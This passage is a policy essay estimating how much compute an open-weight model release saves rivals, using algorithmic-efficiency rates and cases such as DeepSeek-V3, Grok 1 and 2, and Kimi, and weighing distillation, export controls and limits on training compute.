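An 11.5-fold fall in 156 days, extended to a full year, gives a g of about 300. Alibaba's earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B, came out 58 days after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a quarter of the compute. It was slightly behind Meta's model on MMLU-Pro and GPQA and well ahead in mathematics, but it answered only about half as many of the factual questions. If the two models count as equals, g is over 10,000.

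As Shah argued, much of the saving was already available when Meta published its model. Meta had split its compute between parameters and data in close to the best ratio it could measure, but to keep training stable it chose a design that uses every weight on every token. DeepSeek had published a mixture-of-experts model with many of V3's design features in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

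The likely size of this initial inefficiency depends on the true rate of progress. If g is 10, five months of progress would cut the required compute 2.7-fold, so a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ operations with DeepSeek's methods of July 2024, less than a quarter of what Meta used. If g is 3, it would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴. For a rival as skilled as DeepSeek, the weights were therefore worth much less compute than Meta had used, but a rival that knew only Meta's methods would have needed the full amount.

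#### Amodei's trend and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek-V3 was in line with an existing trend, in which the cost of a given capability falls by about 4× a year. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he treated as roughly a year older and as requiring about twice as much compute to match. A year of progress would cut the cost by a factor of four and the lower compute requirement would halve it again, so a cost eight times lower would be quite normal.

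The same trend explains much less of the saving relative to Llama 3.1 405B. At 4× a year, five months of progress gives 1.8×, which leaves more than a sixfold saving unexplained. DeepSeek-V3 therefore looks remarkable only when compared with an inefficient American model.

Amodei's figure of 4× a year was itself a guess. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei starts from Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year for image recognition and says the pace has probably increased a good deal since. He says leading companies regularly find small improvements that cut the compute needed by about 1.2×, sometimes find ones worth 2×, and occasionally find one worth 10×. Byrnes objects that 4× a year for seven years would come to 16,000×, which seems far too much. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 supports that objection, especially since part of the fall came from cheaper chips.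 But Amodei was guessing at the current pace, and the recent rate for GPT-2, 3.8× a year, is close to his figure.

Much of the public argument was about DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. The company got this figure by multiplying its 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At the same price, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. Many commentators instead compared DeepSeek's single run with the entire budgets of American companies.

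DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of a separate R1-series reasoning model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models, which would add compute that DeepSeek never paid for. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, the final training run used the equivalent of 56 hours of the company's total capacity.

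I think the smaller figure is the right replacement cost, because DeepSeek described its methods in detail and a follower could skip many of the experiments.

### Grok models, published late

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, has published the weights of two large language models, both well after training them. The delays make it possible to check how much of the embodied compute's value remained when the weights were released.

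xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) dates the end of that model's initial training to October 2023. The company published the weights on March 17, 2024, without the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, and Synthedia's *X.ai's Grok-1 Model is Officially Open-Source and Larger Than Expected* points out that this is more than four times as many as Meta's Llama 2 70B. The comparison exaggerates the compute involved, because Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a quarter of its weights on each token. Each token therefore took only slightly more operations than in Llama 2 70B. xAI didn't disclose how many tokens it used, but Epoch AI has estimated the total at around 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

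Grok-1 beat Llama 2 in xAI's own tests, but by March 2024 Llama 2 was no longer the best open model. Alibaba had published Qwen-72B, trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in November 2023. Qwen-72B scored 77% on MMLU against Grok-1's 73%, and 79% against 63% on school mathematics problems. Grok-1 was much better at short programming tasks, scoring 63% against 35%. Ten days after xAI's release, the American company Databricks published DBRX, which beat Grok-1 on all three tests. Releasing Grok-1 therefore made better programming ability openly available, but other developers would have done so within two weeks.

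The second model is Grok 2, which xAI announced in August 2024. xAI published the weights a year later. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, while its download page, titled *Grok 2*, describes it as a model xAI trained and used in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as for Llama 3.1 405B.

When Grok 2 was released, it was only slightly better than the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published three weeks earlier. Grok 2 scored 75.5% on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3%. DeepSeek-V3 reached 75.9% that December with about a ninth of Grok 2's estimated compute.

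By August 2025, the leading open models were Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all Chinese, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. Kimi K2 scored 81.1% on MMLU-Pro and was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 2. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* presents xAI's release as part of an effort to challenge China's lead in open models. It was a weak challenge, because the model was a year old and several Chinese models had already passed it.

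Training a model as good as Grok 2 from scratch would still have taken up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025. But the release saved hardly anyone that compute, because a developer who wanted such a model could already download DeepSeek-V3. The license reduced the release's value further. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the license forbids using Grok 2 to develop or train other large models. A foreign military might ignore that condition, but it would have had little reason to, since better models were available to learn from.

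Musk also promised in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He repeated in February 2026 that xAI would publish it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, later reported that the weights were still unavailable. The company has meanwhile released other things on SpaceXAI's public code page, including a programming tool and the algorithm that selects posts on Musk's social network X, but a rival with both would still have to train its own large language model.

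Musk said Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which suggests about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Judged by compute alone, its release would have been very valuable. But in January 2026, just before Grok 3's promised release, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5. It took only about a fiftieth as many operations to train as Grok 3, yet it scored close to GPT-5, which was well ahead of Grok 3.

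xAI's delay with Grok 2 was long by the standards of the field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones, a third of the time xAI waited. A year's delay makes a release nearly worthless to rivals when other developers publish that quickly.

Without those other developers, the delay would have offered less protection. Suppose nobody else had published weights, and a rival had a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute used for Grok 2. At a g of 10, the rival could have trained an equal model after 12 months, just as xAI released Grok 2's weights. At a g of 3, it would have needed 25 months, so the release would have saved it 13 months even though Grok 2 was already a year old.

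## Could a rival short of chips have trained the same model itself?

In the Grok 2 example, a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute could train an equal model after 12 months, if g is 10. That calculation assumes that the rival learns every improvement in method, and that methods would have improved just as fast if nobody had published any weights. If either assumption is wrong, a release could save the rival much more than a few months, even if the compute needed falls very fast.

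### Access to the methods

An improvement a company keeps secret doesn't lower anyone else's training costs. Pilz and colleagues observed that leading developers' advances were spreading mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees changing jobs. Mertens and colleagues found that private methods matter most below the frontier, where a rival trying to match an older model would be working.

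A rival's g is permanently lower if it never learns a method, whereas learning the method late only delays it once. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year for the best-informed developers, and only half of that progress, on a log scale, reaches the rival, the rival's g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With a tenth of the compute and a fixed budget, it would need 24 months instead of 12 before it could train the same model. If its budget grew fourfold a year, it would need 11 months instead of 7.5.

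However, companies find methods harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, points out that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. It lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such insights. To keep the insights from the most capable states, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. I doubt many commercial laboratories would accept all of these measures.

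A rival may not need leaked information. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough encourages others to put in more effort by showing that the goal is reachable. This probably helped the laboratories that built reasoning models within months of o1. But researchers can also take knowledge from trailing laboratories to leading ones, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

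### How many chips the research takes

A rival that can't learn a method might develop it independently if it has enough chips for the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many chips this takes. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations in initial training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips.

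Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied with no more than eight H100 chips, the number in a single server. About half would also have been possible with no more total operations than GPT-2's training used. He concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips.

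The innovations differ enormously in how much compute they took. The last column below assumes that eight H100s run at half their peak speed:

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to relate tokens to one another | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10 months |
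| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 11 months |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3 years |

The half of the innovations that needed less compute is mostly older work. All eight innovations from 2024 took more operations than training GPT-2 did. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett also had no hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations, including the Chinchilla scaling laws and both of the 2024 innovations in the table. His result for eight chips is therefore a poor guide to what a small group could discover today.

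But a rival state has far more than eight chips. The experiments in the whole catalogue total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Huawei's data center in Horinger, which has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, could do that many operations in about ten hours at half its peak speed. In practice the experiments would take much longer, because researchers need the results of one before they can plan the next.

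Published experiments also account for only part of the compute needed. Barnett could not count failed attempts, most later tests of whether an innovation works in large runs, or research inside closed companies, and he excluded post-training. The omitted compute could be very large. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, yet all the experiments in the catalogue took just 4% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, so they might need less compute than the original researchers used.

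Small experiments can also mislead a rival. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two sizes with and without various innovations. The innovations that help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5×, but those that mainly help large runs made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs, two of the most valuable innovations in the field, in this second group.

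They still conclude that restricting hardware can't stop all progress, and DeepSeek is the obvious example. Barnett credits the company with five of the 17 innovations in its V3 model, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. For a state with tens of thousands of chips, I think the final training run is a bigger obstacle to matching an older model than the research behind it.

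### Catch-up that already includes help

The measured rates come from a period when developers constantly learned from one another's models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could study published weights, read the accompanying papers, and train on the outputs of stronger models. Their progress is part of the evidence that the compute needed to match a given level of performance falls quickly. Using that rate to predict how they would have done without releases would be circular, because releases helped produce it.

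Kimi K3 may be an extreme case. In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is poor evidence of what Moonshot could have trained without access to an American model or American chips.

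Scher counted this kind of help because developers will normally have it. *Rosetta Stone* excluded known distilled models from its main estimate, although public information often doesn't show which models are distilled.

Both choices are reasonable, but they answer different questions. The right one depends on which kinds of help would disappear:

| What stops | What the rival can still use | Suitable value of g |
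| --- | --- | --- |
| One release | Other open models, closed models' outputs, published methods | A measured rate that includes distilled models |
| All open releases | Closed models' outputs, published methods | Lower than that rate |
| All open releases and all distillation | Published methods | At most a rate that excludes distilled models |

Scher's approach suits a company deciding whether to publish one model, because everyone else's models will be available either way, but not a government considering whether to restrict open release in general. Suppose the measured g is 10 but would be only 3 without open models or distillation. The rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the compute would catch up in 12 months with them and 25 months without them. The difference matters because a steady stream of releases can keep a rival's lag short indefinitely.

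Nobody has measured how much of the rate depends on this help. Epoch AI cites indirect evidence from Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed in this case.

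Distillation can also make a release less valuable, because a rival that can already distill a closed model through its public service has less need for the weights. If distillation cut the compute needed threefold, the rival with a fixed budget would catch up in 13 months instead of 25 at a g of 3. But the developer of a closed model can block suspicious accounts, while nobody can stop the holder of published weights from generating as much training data as its chips allow. Publishing a model that is better than any other available teacher would therefore let a rival use the model and also help it train successors.

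### What a few months are worth

If the answer for some rival is 11 months, whether that is a short time depends on what defenders or the rival could do in those months.

For dangerous capabilities, Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, restricting laboratory equipment, and paying leading developers to build defensive tools. These preparations can start only once someone has found the capability. If a developer keeps a model private but doesn't test it, defenders may gain nothing from the delay.

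The delay matters most when defenders can finish their work before it ends. If they need six months and an attacker without access to the model would need 11, keeping it private prevents the attack altogether. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks biology may be a harder case. In a July 2026 company statement, he worried that capable models could help someone quickly make a pandemic-level virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. An extra 11 months of exposure could still be disastrous, but an 11-month delay would be too short to build the defense.

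Supporters of open release reply that publishing a model also helps the people fixing the flaws. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 companies and organizations, argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and respond to new threats. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription to a leading model can't protect billions of devices, while a free model running locally might. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the cybersecurity systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason.

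This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but they can get it before attackers do. A developer could let selected security teams use the model first and publish the weights after they have fixed the worst flaws. Pilz and colleagues similarly recommend giving only responsible researchers access to the weights. But selected teams can't cover every small company and public utility, and those are often the slowest to fix flaws.

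A release also frees the chips that a rival would eventually have had to use for its largest training run to match the model. The rival can use them for something else, such as training the downloaded model further for its own purposes. A run with a tenth of the leader's compute would be too small to reproduce the model, but it could be plenty for post-training. DeepSeek used only a little over a tenth as much compute to post-train V3.2 as it did for the initial training.

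The rival's head start may last longer than the catch-up time, because the rival keeps whatever it built with the freed compute. But a laboratory that only adapts other developers' models gets little practice at large training runs and depends on someone else publishing the next model.

In a military or commercial race, a few months with an old model may change very little. A senior engineer at Zhipu made this argument about Chinese releases to Cheung and Wang (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The engineer said that most people lack the compute to run such models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

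The engineer's argument is persuasive for competition between large states, where the side with better models and more chips keeps its advantage. It is weaker for attacks that need few chips and only a fixed level of skill, such as the $24 cyberattacks in the study Scher cited.

### Amodei's ranking

In July 2026, after Kimi K3's release, reports suggested that some American officials wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The open letter was partly a response to this. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organized the letter and that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a statement that *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) dates to July 27.

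Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote for Anthropic that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. He therefore considers chips and distillation much more important than open weights. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and large-scale distillation. He thinks distillation can't give China equal or better models, but can bring its models within "a few months" of the American frontier.

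This ranking would hold even if the compute needed to train a given model never fell. A model trained in China is available to the Chinese government whether or not its developer publishes it, so the release gives the government no capability it couldn't already have had. But publishing an American model better than anything in China would give the Chinese government something new. It would also provide a teacher model that no company could withdraw, so open weights and distillation can't always be ranked separately.

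Amodei's secondary concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because developers can't monitor their use or take them back. He still opposes banning American companies from using them, since legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers. He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He agrees with much of the open letter, including its call for targeted legal measures against improper distillation, but not with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that the question should be settled by testing.

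Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Masnick points out, has never released an open-weight one. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and many of the other signatories build products on them. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* quotes the head of a startup association as saying a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

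### The same rates applied to compute limits

Fast algorithmic progress makes a single release seem less important, but it also weakens any policy that controls AI by controlling chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set number of operations and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. He cites published estimates that required compute falls by 3× to 60× a year. At any rate in that range, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a group of chips too small for governments to find.

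The table below compares the two effects for a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. The last column gives the time until one H100 could train an equal model in a year, running at half its peak speed.

| Annual efficiency factor (g) | Time until a rival with a tenth of the compute catches up (fixed budget) | Time until a single H100 could do it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25 months | 7 years |
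| 10 | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.9 years |

If algorithmic progress is 60× a year, the release saves the rival only seven months, but in less than two years anyone with one advanced chip could start training an equal model. So if the highest estimates are a reason to dismiss the effects of open release, they are also a reason to expect controls on training to fail soon. The single-chip times are probably too short, because many of the largest gains don't carry over to small runs and a single chip has limited memory. The same doubt applies to a small group's catch-up time when it is calculated from the highest estimates.

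Barnett thinks releasing a model can be harmful even if the capability would spread anyway. Governments might be able to monitor the training, but once the weights are public, they would have to find every small group of chips capable of running the model. He rates both algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The months before such a model becomes public are the last in which a government could still restrain AI development if it wanted to.

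Few people claim that any model released so far is dangerous in Barnett's sense, and the agreement he describes does not exist. His argument concerns future models. He admits that nobody knows which capabilities would make a model that dangerous, and he recommends acting early for that reason. Export controls have a more modest purpose. Stout, who considers them a costly failure, says that at best they "buy time". Their value depends on what the United States does with that time.

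### Releases by developers who are short of chips

The Chinese developers that NTIA worried about in 2024 now publish the strongest open models themselves, although they are still short of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States, which put it two years behind. Moonshot still released the full weights of Kimi K3 that July. Downloads of Chinese open models had first exceeded those of American ones in 2025.

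Companies in this position have several reasons to publish their models. A Zhipu executive said that Americans would not accept a closed service from a Chinese company, so the company had to be open to enter the US market. Cheung and Wang add that outside developers improve the published models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of compute, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to the models. Publishing also lets Chinese laboratories avoid repeating one another's training runs. The United States also benefits because American companies can use the models and study their methods.

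Third parties with much less compute than either country often gain the most from a released model. Suppose a national research institute can use 100 H100s for three months. At half their peak speed, the chips would perform about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. If its compute stayed fixed, the institute would need two and a half years at a g of 3, or 14 months at a g of 10, to match that model. A group with eight H100s would need almost five years at a g of 3, or a little over two at a g of 10. Most such groups would never try to train such a model themselves. Singapore's national AI program, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

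A criminal group or a small hostile state can get the same access. But while several Chinese companies are competing to release strong models, a single release may spare such groups a wait of only weeks or months for the next equally good one.

China may stop allowing companies to publish their strongest models freely. Cheung and Wang describe growing support among Chinese legal scholars for a tiered system, in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review to publish frontier models, and could not normally publish the most sensitive ones. The Ministry of Commerce has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. If such limits led to fewer strong releases, each remaining one would save third parties more time, even if algorithmic progress continued at the same rate.
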